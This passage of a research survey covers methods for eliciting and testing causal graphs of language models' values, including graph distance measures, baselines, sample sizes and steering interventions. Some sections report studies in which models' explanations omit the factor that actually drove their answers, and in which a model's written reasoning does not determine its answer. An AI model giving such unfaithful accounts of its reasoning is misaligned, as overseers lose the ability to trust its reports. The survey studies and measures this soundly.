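Some studies found little sign that memorisation drives their results. *DMCD* (2026) asked its model to complete distinctive sentences from the benchmark papers and to identify the papers from their variables, and found no evidence that memorised graphs explained its scores. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026), a method that combines model judgments with data gained no more on the networks that were easiest to identify than on the others, although another language model rated how easy they were to identify. Batool and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the variables in six datasets. It named all 11 in Sachs, a well-known network of cell signals, and at most four in any other, so they left Sachs out of their main results. On the other five, their combined method scored between 0.68 and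 0.98.

Li and Russo wanted graphs that a model could not have memorised whole, so they generated random ones. They matched each graph to a set of concepts in CauseNet, a large collection of cause-and-effect claims from the web, so that the claims among those concepts formed exactly the same pattern of arrows. A model may have seen each claim before, but it has very probably not seen the complete graph.

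### Combining stated edges with data

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that language models shouldn't decide whether an edge exists or which way it points. Their theoretical argument is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal model predicts each variable from its direct causes. If rain makes people walk carefully only by making the ground wet, then rain is irrelevant to predicting how they walk once we know the ground is wet, but a language model still takes the word "rain" into account. This shows that the training method doesn't force a model to represent causes. The model could still have learned correct causal claims from text and be able to repeat them when asked, which may be enough for a stated graph.

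Their practical argument is stronger. Many published results rely on prompts that already contain the answer, such as a sentence from the medical literature stating that a gene causes a disease. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 14 small benchmark datasets, with either hand-refined background text or general text from sources such as Wikipedia. They then took a standard score for how well a graph fits the data and added a bonus for the model's edges. With the general text, most of the model's wrong edges remained despite the data.

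Other researchers report that stated edges and data work better together than either does alone. Srivastava and colleagues ran the PC algorithm but didn't allow it to delete an edge that the language model had proposed, and used the model's edge directions first. Li and Russo let the model orient edges that the data supported, but not add any. The table shows the F1 scores on graphs chosen to prevent the model from answering from memory.

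| Graph | Variables | Data alone | Language model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 11 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's | 11 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Random graphs from CauseNet | 5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Random graphs from CauseNet | 10 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Random graphs from CauseNet | 15 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

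The combination does best in every row, but only by a small margin on the larger graphs. The CauseNet results may also overstate the language model's accuracy, because Li and Russo had another model write the variable descriptions after giving it the correct graph. When the language model's edges were poor and the statistical tests were good, adding the edges lowered F1 by 0.12 on average.

Wu and colleagues propose letting a language model suggest where to search, then using a statistical score to choose the graph. The model can still influence that choice. Standard scores rate X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z as equally good, for the same reason that the PC algorithm can't tell them apart. If the model's suggestions lead the search to one of these graphs first, they may determine the direction of the arrows without anyone noticing.

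An analyst might likewise use GPT-4o's stated graph, which describes people, to orient the undirected lines in a value graph of Gemma or Llama. The data about the model don't determine the direction of those lines, so the added arrows would reflect human psychology rather than the model's values.

### Reporting known decision weights

To state an accurate causal graph of itself, a model would need information about what influences its own answers. Its reports of these influences are hard to check when the true influences are unknown, so Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025, *Self-Interpretability*) trained known influences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

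The researchers invented 100 agents, each of which makes one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between two condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each agent has five random weights between −100 and +100, one per attribute, and picks the option with the higher weighted sum. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +50 for natural light and −70 for ceiling height, and the other attributes are equal. Condo A, with 0.9 for light and 0.8 for height, gets 45 − 56 = −11. Condo B, with 0.5 for light and 0.2 for height, gets 25 − 14 = +11, so Macbeth picks B. The causal graph of his decision has five arrows into the choice, one from each attribute, and each arrow is labeled with that attribute's weight.

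The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune each model on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. The weights themselves never appear in the training data.
2. Have the model make 50 new choices for each agent, and estimate the weights it actually uses by logistic regression. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.
3. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, ten times per agent, and average the answers.
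4. Compare the reported weights with the estimated ones.

The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because those were in other conversations. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar design with the Qwen3 models and also keeps choices and reports in separate conversations.

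Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the correct weights of 50 agents and tested them on the other 50, and vice versa. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with 100 new agents for whom the researchers had instilled no weights and the models followed their own assumptions, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

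These self-reports track the actual weights, but only roughly. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for 29 per cent of the variance in the actual ones, and 0.75 means 56 per cent. The models may not have examined their own decision-making. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the fine-tuning could have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model then retrieves. Plunkett and colleagues also leave this possibility open. For someone who only wants a correct graph, the source of the report may not matter until the model changes. If steering altered the model's choices but not the stored fact, the report would be out of date.

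The experiment also covers only arrows from an option's features to a choice. A value graph needs arrows from one disposition to another, and the experiment doesn't show that models can report those.

### Comparing explanations with measured effects

Researchers can also check a model's explanation without instilling anything in the model, by changing the question. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It picked the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials, and its explanations mentioned age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it picked the other candidate, now the woman, in 70 per cent of trials, and the explanations never mentioned gender.

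Their method turns this into a score. For each question, a second language model (GPT-4o) lists the concepts in it, such as the candidates' ages, and writes versions in which one concept is changed or removed. The researchers then collect 50 answers to each version and compute two numbers per concept:

- The causal concept effect is how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over answers y of P(y | edited) × ln[P(y | edited) / P(y | original)], averaged over the edits. If an edit takes the answers from 80:20 to 50:50, the effect is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22.
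- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. A statistical model pools information across questions, because most questions have only a few concepts.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is who is generally incompetent. These are the results for GPT-4o:

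| Concept | Measured effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation between the columns is −0.50 without pooling and −0.34 with it. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations leave this out.

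Over 30 questions about social bias, the score was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty ranges are wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on the bias questions), so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Explanations carry some information about what influenced the answer, but they can omit the largest influence. In one medical case, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answer, and none of its explanations mentioned it.

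The score ignores direction, since the divergence is never negative and a mention counts whether or not it gets the direction right. An explanation that cites wealth as a reason to choose the rich man would count in full even if wealth had made the model less likely to choose him. If the graph's arrows have signs, researchers would also need to compare the signs. Matton and colleagues also note that changing one concept at a time can fail when concepts are correlated.

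### Editing what the model has written

Models often write out a checklist or a plan before answering. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text acts as the model's internal causal graph, with each item leading to the answer. They edited the text and checked whether the answer changed to match.

The researchers chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer. In chemistry grading, the model marks each item of a rubric true or false, and the grade is the total points for the true items. If the items are worth 2, 3 and 3 points and the model marks the second one false, the grade should be 5. The researchers then change that mark to true and ask again with the edited rubric and the same student answer, and the grade should now be 8. They also used fact-checking with yes-or-no sub-questions, checking statements against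 tables with a written query, and predicting a program's output from a step-by-step trace.

The first measure is how often the original answer matches the model's own text. The second is stricter and requires the answer to match both before and after the edit. Averaged over 12 open models, the stricter figure was lower by 18 percentage points on grading, 24 on fact-checking, 24 on program traces and 7 on tables. The original answers of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own program traces 74 per cent of the time, but only 16 per cent matched both before and after the edit. The model probably worked out the output directly from the code, which was still in the prompt. A match between a model's text and its answer is therefore poor evidence that the text produced the answer.

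Some of the failures may be reasonable, because a model given a rubric that contradicts the student's answer might well rely on the answer instead. But telling the models that the text might have been edited and should take priority gave mixed results. With the strongest wording, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that passed both tests rose from 52 to 63 per cent on grading but fell from 31 to 21 per cent on fact-checking. Fine-tuning on pairs of answers, one that followed the edit and one that ignored it, raised the grading figure to 73 per cent but left the fact-checking figure at 29 per cent.

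The gap nearly disappeared when the model passed its checklist to a program that applied the rule. Here the program produces the answer, so the model only has to copy the edited list correctly. Using a program makes the system easier to control, but it doesn't show that the model's own decisions depend on what it writes.

The same applies to a stated value graph. GPT-4o, Gemma and Llama wrote their graphs in response to a separate prompt, so the graph wasn't present when Gemma and Llama answered the questionnaires.

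### Checks for a stated graph

- **Rename the variables.** *Caliper* (2026) gives a procedure that replaces each name, including its other grammatical forms, with X₁, X₂ and so on, starting with the longest names. The order matters for Kang and colleagues' list, where "Social" is one value and "Social Cynicism" another. If an edge survives the renaming, it probably came from the prompt, for example from the order of the list.
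- **Test recall.** Give the model only the name of the dataset or paper and ask for the variables, then for the edges. If it can supply them, score it on a graph that appeared after its training data ended.
- **Repeat the elicitation.** Use several wordings, shuffle the variables, try more than one model, and publish how often each edge appears in each direction.
- **Compare with measured effects.** For a graph about people, this means experiments on people. For a graph about the model, it means steering one variable and measuring the others, which can also test a model's predictions of its own side effects.

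## Choosing a measure of faithfulness and the number of runs

A researcher can judge a causal graph by how many of its arrows are right, by how many effects of steering it predicts correctly, or by whether it also gets the direction and size of those effects right. These measures can give different results. Suppose the true graph is A → B → C. One researcher proposes a fork, with arrows from A to B and from A to C, and another proposes the reversed chain, C → B → A.

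### Wrong arrows

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of pairs of variables that two graphs connect differently. The fork lacks the arrow from B to C and has an extra one from A to C, so its distance from the truth is 2. The reversed chain has two arrows backwards, so its distance is also 2 when each reversal counts once. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), an overview of causal discovery for time series, warns that reversed edges make the SHD ambiguous. If a reversal counts as one deletion plus one addition, the reversed chain's distance is 4.

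Precision and recall depend on a similar choice, because an analyst can compare arrows or just links, ignoring direction:

| Measure | Fork | Reversed chain |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming distance | 2 | 2 |
| Precision and recall, links only | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Precision and recall, arrows | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Wrong effects, out of 6 | 1 | 6 |

The reversed chain gets a perfect score on one measure but fails on two others. The last row matters most for someone who wants to steer a model.

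### Wrong effects

Three variables form six ordered pairs, and for each pair a graph implies that changing the first variable either does or doesn't change the second. In the true graph, A affects B and C, B affects C, and there are no other effects. The fork gets five pairs right and misses only the effect of B on C. The reversed chain implies that C affects B and A and that B affects A, so it is wrong about all six.

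Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, developed a measure along these lines, but for an analyst who has only observational data. Such an analyst can compute the effect of X on Y by holding X's direct causes fixed:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z of those causes.

In the earlier example of 100 roles, where Security drives both Conformity and Tradition, this means looking at high-Security and low-Security roles separately. Among roles with high Conformity, Tradition is high in 80 per cent of those with high Security and 20 per cent of those with low Security. The average, 50 per cent, is the true rate of high Tradition when Conformity is set high. The structural intervention distance (SID) counts the ordered pairs of variables for which this calculation can give a wrong result if the analyst takes the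 direct causes from the candidate graph.

The fork has an SID of 1 and the reversed chain an SID of 6, the same as in the table, but the fork's error is now in a different pair. An analyst who follows the fork's arrows holds A fixed when studying B's effect on C, and so finds that effect in the data even though the fork has no arrow from B to C. When studying C's effect on B, the analyst also holds A fixed, finds that B and C are still correlated, and wrongly concludes that C affects B.

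*Adjustment Identification Distance* (Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald, 2024) treats the SID as one of a family of distances, each assuming a different way of using the graph. In the ancestor version, the analyst assumes that X affects only its successors. This version detects the fork's error in B's effect on C. It also suits steering better, since researchers there use the graph to predict which values will change.

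The two versions can differ greatly on larger graphs. Suppose the true graph of 17 values has all 136 possible arrows, and a researcher publishes only the chain left by transitive reduction, which Kang and colleagues used to simplify their figures. The ancestor distance is 0 because every value has the same successors in both graphs, but the SID is (17 − 2)² = 225 out of a possible 272, by a formula that Henckel and colleagues prove. Researchers should therefore compute the SID of a value graph from the full graph rather than the reduced one.

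The SID also doesn't penalize superfluous arrows. Peters and Bühlmann prove that it is 0 whenever the candidate contains every true arrow, even if it has others, because holding the extra variables fixed does no harm if there are enough data. In one of their five-variable examples, adding an arrow and reversing an arrow both give an SHD of 1, but the SID is 0 for the addition and 8 for the reversal. With 17 values, a single wrong arrow can lead to errors in up to 32 effects. But superfluous arrows matter for steering, because the graph may then predict a side effect that never happens.

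The SID is also not symmetric. If the true graph has no arrows, every candidate scores 0, but an empty candidate scores above 0 if the true graph has at least one arrow. The SID is therefore a poor way to compare two estimated graphs, such as Gemma's and Llama's, when neither is known to be true. Averaging the scores from both directions makes it symmetric, but *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) shows that two graphs can then be further apart than the sum of their distances to a third.

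Graphs from the PC algorithm are also harder to score because they can contain undirected lines. Here the result would be A — B — C, which covers the true chain, the reversed chain and the graph with both arrows leaving B, with 0, 6 and 3 wrong effects respectively. Peters and Bühlmann suggest reporting the lowest and highest score. Henckel and colleagues prefer to convert the true graph into the same undirected form, which gives a distance of 0 here. That score gives the algorithm full credit for finding everything the data could show, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether steering A will change C.

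These measures can rank methods differently, so it makes sense to report more than one. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026), for example, gives the SHD in its main text and the ancestor distance in an appendix.

### Sign and size

None of the measures so far accounts for the sign or size of an effect. Predicting these requires a number on each arrow of the graph. If all effects are linear, multiplying the numbers along each path from one variable to another, and then adding the products, gives the total effect. For example, if each point of A raises B by 0.5 and each point of B lowers C by 0.4, then each point of A lowers C by 0.2 through B.

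In Han and colleagues' experiment, adding "You value Power" to GPT-4o's prompt raised Achievement by 0.49 and lowered Universalism by 1.10. A forecast of +0.5 for both values correctly predicts that both will change, but it gets only one sign right and its average error is 0.8 points. A forecast of +0.2 and −0.4 gets both signs right, with an average error of 0.5. A researcher who plans to use the graph to steer the model would probably prefer the second forecast, even though the first is almost exact for Achievement.

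Checking the sizes of effects requires real interventions, and few researchers have done it. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (Gentzel, Garant and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 91 computer science papers from 2014 to 2018 that evaluated a causal method. Of these, 55 per cent used structural measures, among which the survey counts the SID, and 14 per cent compared predictions with measured or simulated effects of interventions. Only 7 per cent made that comparison with data from a real system. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (Garant, 2016) found that structural measures often correspond poorly to the accuracy of the estimated effects.

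Graph distances also require a true graph, which nobody has for a language model's values. Geneticists have the same problem. *PACER* (2026) uses the SHD and SID on a small network of cell signals with an accepted graph. On large gene datasets without one, it scores a graph by how well it explains the effects of switching genes off. One such measure, the mean Wasserstein distance, takes each pair of genes that the graph links, compares one gene's activity with and without the other switched off, and averages the distances over all pairs. It measures the size of an effect but not its direction.

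### How often successors and non-successors change

Kang and colleagues also scored their value graphs without a true graph. They compared each steering run with a baseline role and noted which value scores differed. For two values v and w, let

c(w, v) = (runs in which both v and w changed) / (runs in which v changed).

The successor rate of v is the average of c(w, v) over all of v's successors, and the non-successor rate is the average over the other values. Both averages exclude v itself, since c(v, v) is always 1. Kang and colleagues call the successor rate the graph's prediction accuracy, but it means little without the non-successor rate, because a role prompt that changes every value gives a successor rate of 1 for any graph. A successor rate well above the non-successor rate is evidence in the graph's favour.

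We can see how the rates behave by returning to A → B → C. Suppose there are three runs, each acting directly on one of the values, and every change passes down the chain. Steering A then changes all three values, steering B changes B and C, and steering C changes only C. These are the rates, averaged over the values that have successors or non-successors:

| Graph | Successor rate | Non-successor rate |
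|---|---|---|
| True chain | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fork | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Reversed chain | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The fork has the same successor rate as the true chain, so only the non-successor rate shows that it is missing an arrow. Even the true graph has a non-successor rate of 0.50, because c(w, v) uses every run in which v changed, whatever caused the change. B changed in two runs, one of those times because A did, so A counts as a non-successor of B that changed. To bring the true graph's rate down to 0, researchers would have to know which value each run acted on directly and compute c(w, v) only from runs that acted directly on v.

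"Changed" here means any difference from the baseline score, which creates two problems. One is that answers can vary by chance. Suppose asking the same question again flips one answer in ten. Even if steering has no effect, a value with six questions will have at least one flipped answer in 47 per cent of runs, and a value with twelve questions in 72 per cent. Repeating the baseline role several times would show how large a difference chance can produce, and only larger differences should count as changes.

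The other problem is that the success rate ignores the direction of change. A graph may include the arrow Understanding → Empathy because greater understanding is supposed to increase empathy, but a run that raises Understanding and lowers Empathy still counts as a success. A stricter rate would give each arrow a sign and count a run as a success only if the successor moved in the predicted direction. Random signs would be right about half the time, so this rate also has a natural baseline.

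### What a graph has to beat

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would achieve. In *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, Petersen (2024) generated 1,000 random graphs with five variables and seven edges and compared them with a true graph that had eight edges. When edge direction was ignored, the random graphs had a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75, which could be mistaken for the scores of a good algorithm. They scored this well because only ten edges are possible among five variables and the true graph contains eight of them, so most guessed edges are correct.

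If M links are possible, the true graph has T links and the candidate has E, then placing the candidate's links at random gives an average precision of T/M and an average recall of E/M. The number of correct links follows the hypergeometric distribution, which provides an exact test of whether the candidate does better than chance. In a study of depression and heart disease in Danish men, an algorithm and a pair of experts each drew 30 of 231 possible links, and 10 of them were the same. Random placement would give about four matches on average, and ten or more with probability 0.002. The algorithm therefore did better than chance, although two thirds of its links were wrong by the experts' graph.

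For other measures, the analyst can also score random graphs with the same number of edges as the candidate. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) does this for the SHD and reports how often the random graph does at least as well. The comparison can change which method looks best. Petersen ran five algorithms on the Sachs data on cell signals, where the accepted graph has 20 arrows. NOTEARS had the lowest SHD of the five, 22, and the PC algorithm had 23, although a graph with no edges would score 20. But NOTEARS drew only 16 edges, and random graphs with 16 edges average 27.1, while random graphs with PC's 24 edges average 31.5. PC therefore improved on random graphs by 8.5, compared with 5.1 for NOTEARS.

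For successor and non-successor rates, the random graphs should match the candidate in the number of successor pairs as well as arrows. A chain of 17 values has 16 arrows and 136 successor pairs, while a graph in which one value points to the other 16 also has 16 arrows but only 16 successor pairs. An easy way to match both numbers is to shuffle the names of the values on the candidate graph, for example 1,000 times. Kang and colleagues instead compared their graphs with ones written by language models and one based on ValueBench's grouping of values. They note that the ValueBench graph was too sparse to give statistically reliable results.

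A graph can beat random graphs just because some values change more readily than others. Suppose Social changes in 80 per cent of runs and Religious in 20 per cent, whichever value is steered. A graph whose arrows all point to Social will have a high successor rate and will beat most shuffled graphs, but it contains no information about which value affects which. The candidate should also beat a forecast that ignores the graph and predicts each value's change from its average over all steering runs outside the test.

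This second baseline can be hard to beat. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models along directions for about 50 behaviours, such as initiative and empathy, and scored 67 behaviours each time. The behaviour being measured explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variance in the size of the effects, while the behaviour being steered explained 5 to 15 per cent. Ranking behaviours by their average change picked out the largest side effects better than a forecaster they had built, which uses the steering direction and the model's activations. Of the ranking's top five behaviours, 42 to 54 per cent were among the largest tenth of measured effects, compared with 25 to 34 per cent of the forecaster's top five.

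The forecaster did better on direction. For the side effects it expected to be largest, it predicted the sign correctly in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. A value graph may also do better on direction, which is another reason to put signs on its arrows.

### How many runs

Each c(w, v) is a proportion estimated from a limited number of runs. An inequality proved by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding gives a safe sample size. If n runs are independent and each either counts or doesn't, the probability that the observed proportion is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this to δ and solving for n gives

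n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. Then ln(40) = 3.689, and dividing by 0.005 gives 738 runs. An error of at most 0.10 with the same confidence requires 185 runs.

With 17 values there are 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs. If each proportion has a 5 per cent chance of missing its margin, about 14 of them could miss. To have 95 per cent confidence in all 272, we can divide δ by 272, because the chance that at least one misses is no more than the sum of the separate chances. The numerator becomes ln(10,880) = 9.295, and n rises to 1,859, which is about two and a half times the number of runs needed for one pair.

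Steering v once and scoring the other 16 values covers 16 pairs in one run, so the full set takes 17 × 1,859 = 31,603 runs. With six questions per value, that is about 3.2 million answers, which is feasible for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one. Only runs in which v changed count towards c(w, v), so if steering changes v in 40 per cent of attempts, the full set takes 2.5 times as many attempts.

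The runs also have to be independent. Runs that share a role are not, so researchers who want to generalise to new roles should count roles rather than runs. Kang and colleagues tested on 25 roles, which gives a margin of ±0.27. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise, but by less than the number of pairs suggests, because the same roles contribute to every pair.

Hoeffding's bound requires more runs than the usual normal approximation, which requires 385 for a proportion near 0.5 and 139 for one near 0.1. However, the approximation is less reliable for small samples and extreme proportions, while the bound holds for any sample size. The bound also provides certified intervals for interchange intervention accuracy, a measure used to test graphs of a model's internal computation.

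For the average size of a change, the number of runs needed depends on the range of possible results. A value score runs from −1 to +1, so a change can be anything from −2 to +2, a range of 4 instead of 1. This multiplies the number of runs given by the formula by 4² = 16, so a margin of ±0.2 points requires 738 runs. Changes are usually much smaller than the maximum, so an interval based on their observed spread will normally be narrower, but it relies on an approximation.

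### Testing many effects at once

A researcher may also want to know which effects are real. As with the PC algorithm's links, some pairs will pass a test by chance. If no value affects any other, about 14 of the 272 pairs would pass at the 0.05 level. The same can happen in the statistical evaluation of the gene-network method *PSGRN*, which counts a predicted link as correct if switching off the first gene changes the second with a p-value below 0.05.

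The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each pair then needs a p-value below 0.05/272, or about 0.00018. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5 per cent, but it misses many real effects.

False discovery control is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the effects that the researcher reports. The standard procedure, named after Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, has three steps:

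1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m, where q is the share of false discoveries the researcher will accept.
3. Report the effects with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, and q is 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is below its limit and the last two are above theirs, so the procedure reports three effects. The Bonferroni correction would report one, and uncorrected testing would report four. If the procedure reports 60 of the 272 pairs, on average no more than about three should be false. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. It also requires the researcher to include every test, not just those for pairs that looked promising.

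Ong and colleagues applied this procedure to 3,432 effects in the model Gemma-3-4B and found 1,124 significant. They treated the rest as zero, which is convenient for drawing a graph, but a nonsignificant result doesn't show that an effect is absent. The smallest effect they could detect was typically about 0.1 points on their four-point scale, so weaker effects would usually be missing from the graph. To justify leaving out an arrow, a researcher can choose in advance the largest effect that is small enough to ignore, such as 0.1 points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies between −0.1 and +0.1. If the interval is wider than that, the data don't show whether the arrow belongs in the graph.

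## Intervening on one value without moving the others

A test of an arrow from A to B needs an intervention that affects B only through A. Suppose a researcher tests the arrow from Achievement to Economic by giving a model the role of an ambitious banker, and both scores rise. The ambition may have raised Achievement, which then raised Economic. Or the word "banker" may have raised Economic directly, in which case extra runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

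Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, restates the philosopher James Woodward's three conditions for an ideal intervention on A as a test of its effect on B:

1. The intervention alone determines A, overriding A's usual causes.
2. It affects B only through A.
3. It is statistically independent of every other cause of B that acts by a route bypassing A.

An intervention that fails the first condition is called soft. One that fails the second is called "fat-handed", because it directly changes another value as well as its target. The banker role is both soft and fat-handed. Steering Achievement only in conversations about money would break the third condition, because the Economic score would be high there even without the steering. Assigning interventions to questions at random prevents this problem, but it doesn't correct fat-handedness.

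### Fat-handed and ambiguous interventions

Interventions on people's minds rarely meet these conditions. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that they are likely to be fat-handed and soft, and that no conceptual tools exist for drawing causal conclusions from them. For instance, a therapist treating insomnia may restrict a patient's hours in bed and try to change how the patient thinks about sleep. If the patient's mood improves, either change could be responsible. Eronen (2020), in a paper of the same title, adds that measurement problems make it hard to tell how fat-handed an intervention was.

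Eronen also worries about holding other causes fixed, which seems realistic only for groups of people. Findings about groups don't establish what causes what in an individual. Much of this problem doesn't arise with language models, because a researcher can put the same question to the same model with and without the intervention. But the intervention can still be fat-handed, meaning that it directly changes other variables besides the target.

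An intervention can also be ambiguous if the variable combines quantities with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give the example of total cholesterol, the sum of a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). In their made-up numbers, a patient with medium total cholesterol has a 0.8 chance of heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, but a 0.1 chance if LDL is low and HDL is high. So setting total cholesterol to medium has no single effect, because the result depends on which drug or diet is used. A randomised trial of one drug would still produce one number, and nothing in the trial would reveal the ambiguity.

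A value score is a total of the same kind. In Kang and colleagues' questionnaire, "Should I continue until everything is perfect?" and "Should I hang around doing nothing?" both count towards Achievement. An intervention could raise the score by making the model more perfectionist or by making it less idle, and these two changes might well have different effects on Anxiety Disorder.

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In a second version of the example, Spirtes and Scheines let the risk of heart disease depend only on total cholesterol, so every way of reaching medium cholesterol gives the same risk, 0.3. The effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone, is still ambiguous. Researchers can check whether the ambiguity matters in a value graph by raising Achievement by the same amount through different questions and seeing whether the other scores respond in the same way.

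### What a fat-handed intervention can still show

Dong thinks researchers give up on fat-handed interventions too quickly. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman had argued that obesity is a poor causal variable because lowering it through exercise and lowering it through diet would change mortality by different amounts. Dong replies that this could happen even if obesity has one consistent effect, since exercise may also prolong life in ways that don't involve obesity. Researchers can either estimate that separate effect from other data and subtract it, or adjust for a variable on the path that produces it.

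Suppose the banker role raises Achievement by 0.4 and Economic by 0.3. If the role affected Economic only through Achievement, each point of Achievement would raise Economic by 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. But if a banker with no stated ambition has the usual Achievement score and an Economic score 0.2 higher than usual, only 0.1 of the increase in Economic can be attributed to Achievement, and the estimate falls to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

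The result of the subtraction depends on the prompts chosen for comparison. In Han and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, the prompt "You value Power" raised Security by 0.47, perhaps because any such prompt raises it. The prompts for Achievement, Universalism and Benevolence raised Security by 0.65 on average, and subtracting that average suggests that Power lowers Security by 0.18. Without Benevolence, whose prompt had an unusually large effect, the average is 0.44 and Power seems to have almost no effect. Both comparisons assume that the other values don't themselves affect Security, which is also unknown.

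Dong's defence covers only interventions that fail one of the three conditions, and Dong suspects that those failing two or three will rarely be usable. Eronen claims that psychological interventions typically fail two. Softness seems the lesser problem, because economists routinely learn from soft interventions, which they call instruments. But an instrument must affect the outcome only through the cause under study, so avoiding changes to other variables matters even more for a soft intervention than for an ideal one.

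Combining several interventions can help. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) proposes perturbing psychological variables in experiments, then searching for relationships that stay the same across conditions. This search is meant to separate direct causes from longer causal paths. The paper applies the method to data on attitudes to eating meat.

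### Comparing the tools

Role prompts are the least precise way to intervene on one value. Kang and colleagues found that a role changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 for an SAE feature. They conclude that features act more precisely because they directly affect fewer values, which then affect others through the graph.

The low counts for features may include changes due to chance. If just one answer in 20 flipped by chance, about 4.5 of 17 six-question scores would change without any steering. A feature may therefore actually move fewer than 4 values.

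For testing arrows, though, the relevant number is probably higher. A test of the arrow from A to B uses runs in which A changed. If every feature changed exactly 4.3 values, each of the other 16 values would change in about 21 per cent of those runs. In Gemma's results, they changed in roughly half. It seems that some features change very few values and others change many at once, and that most of the runs in which a given value changes come from the second kind.

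An explicit instruction, such as "You value Power", can be narrower than a role because it leaves out the name, job and gender. Pan and colleagues wrote four personas, each devoted to one value in discussions of climate change, and had a language model score the answers to 20 questions from 0 to 10. The technology and economics persona raised the score for its own value by 2.55 points and lowered the score for scientific accuracy by 1.00. The social justice persona raised the score for social justice by 2.80 points and the score for concern for future generations by 0.90. Most other side effects were under one point.

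A steering direction avoids prompt wording at run time, but researchers usually compute it from prompted answers. If a social justice persona also makes the model more opinionated, the direction will include opinionatedness. An SAE feature is fine-grained and isn't computed from prompted answers, but *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a blog post on causal claims about language models, warns that "granularity is not validity". Researchers still have to check what a feature does before using it to intervene on one value.

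### The net steering effect

Pan and colleagues measured how much steering directions interfere with one another and tried to correct for it. They used 1,255 climate questions from StackExchange and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and future ethics (obligations to later generations). For each value, they computed what they call a contrast direction in the standard way, by comparing a suitable persona with a neutral prompt.

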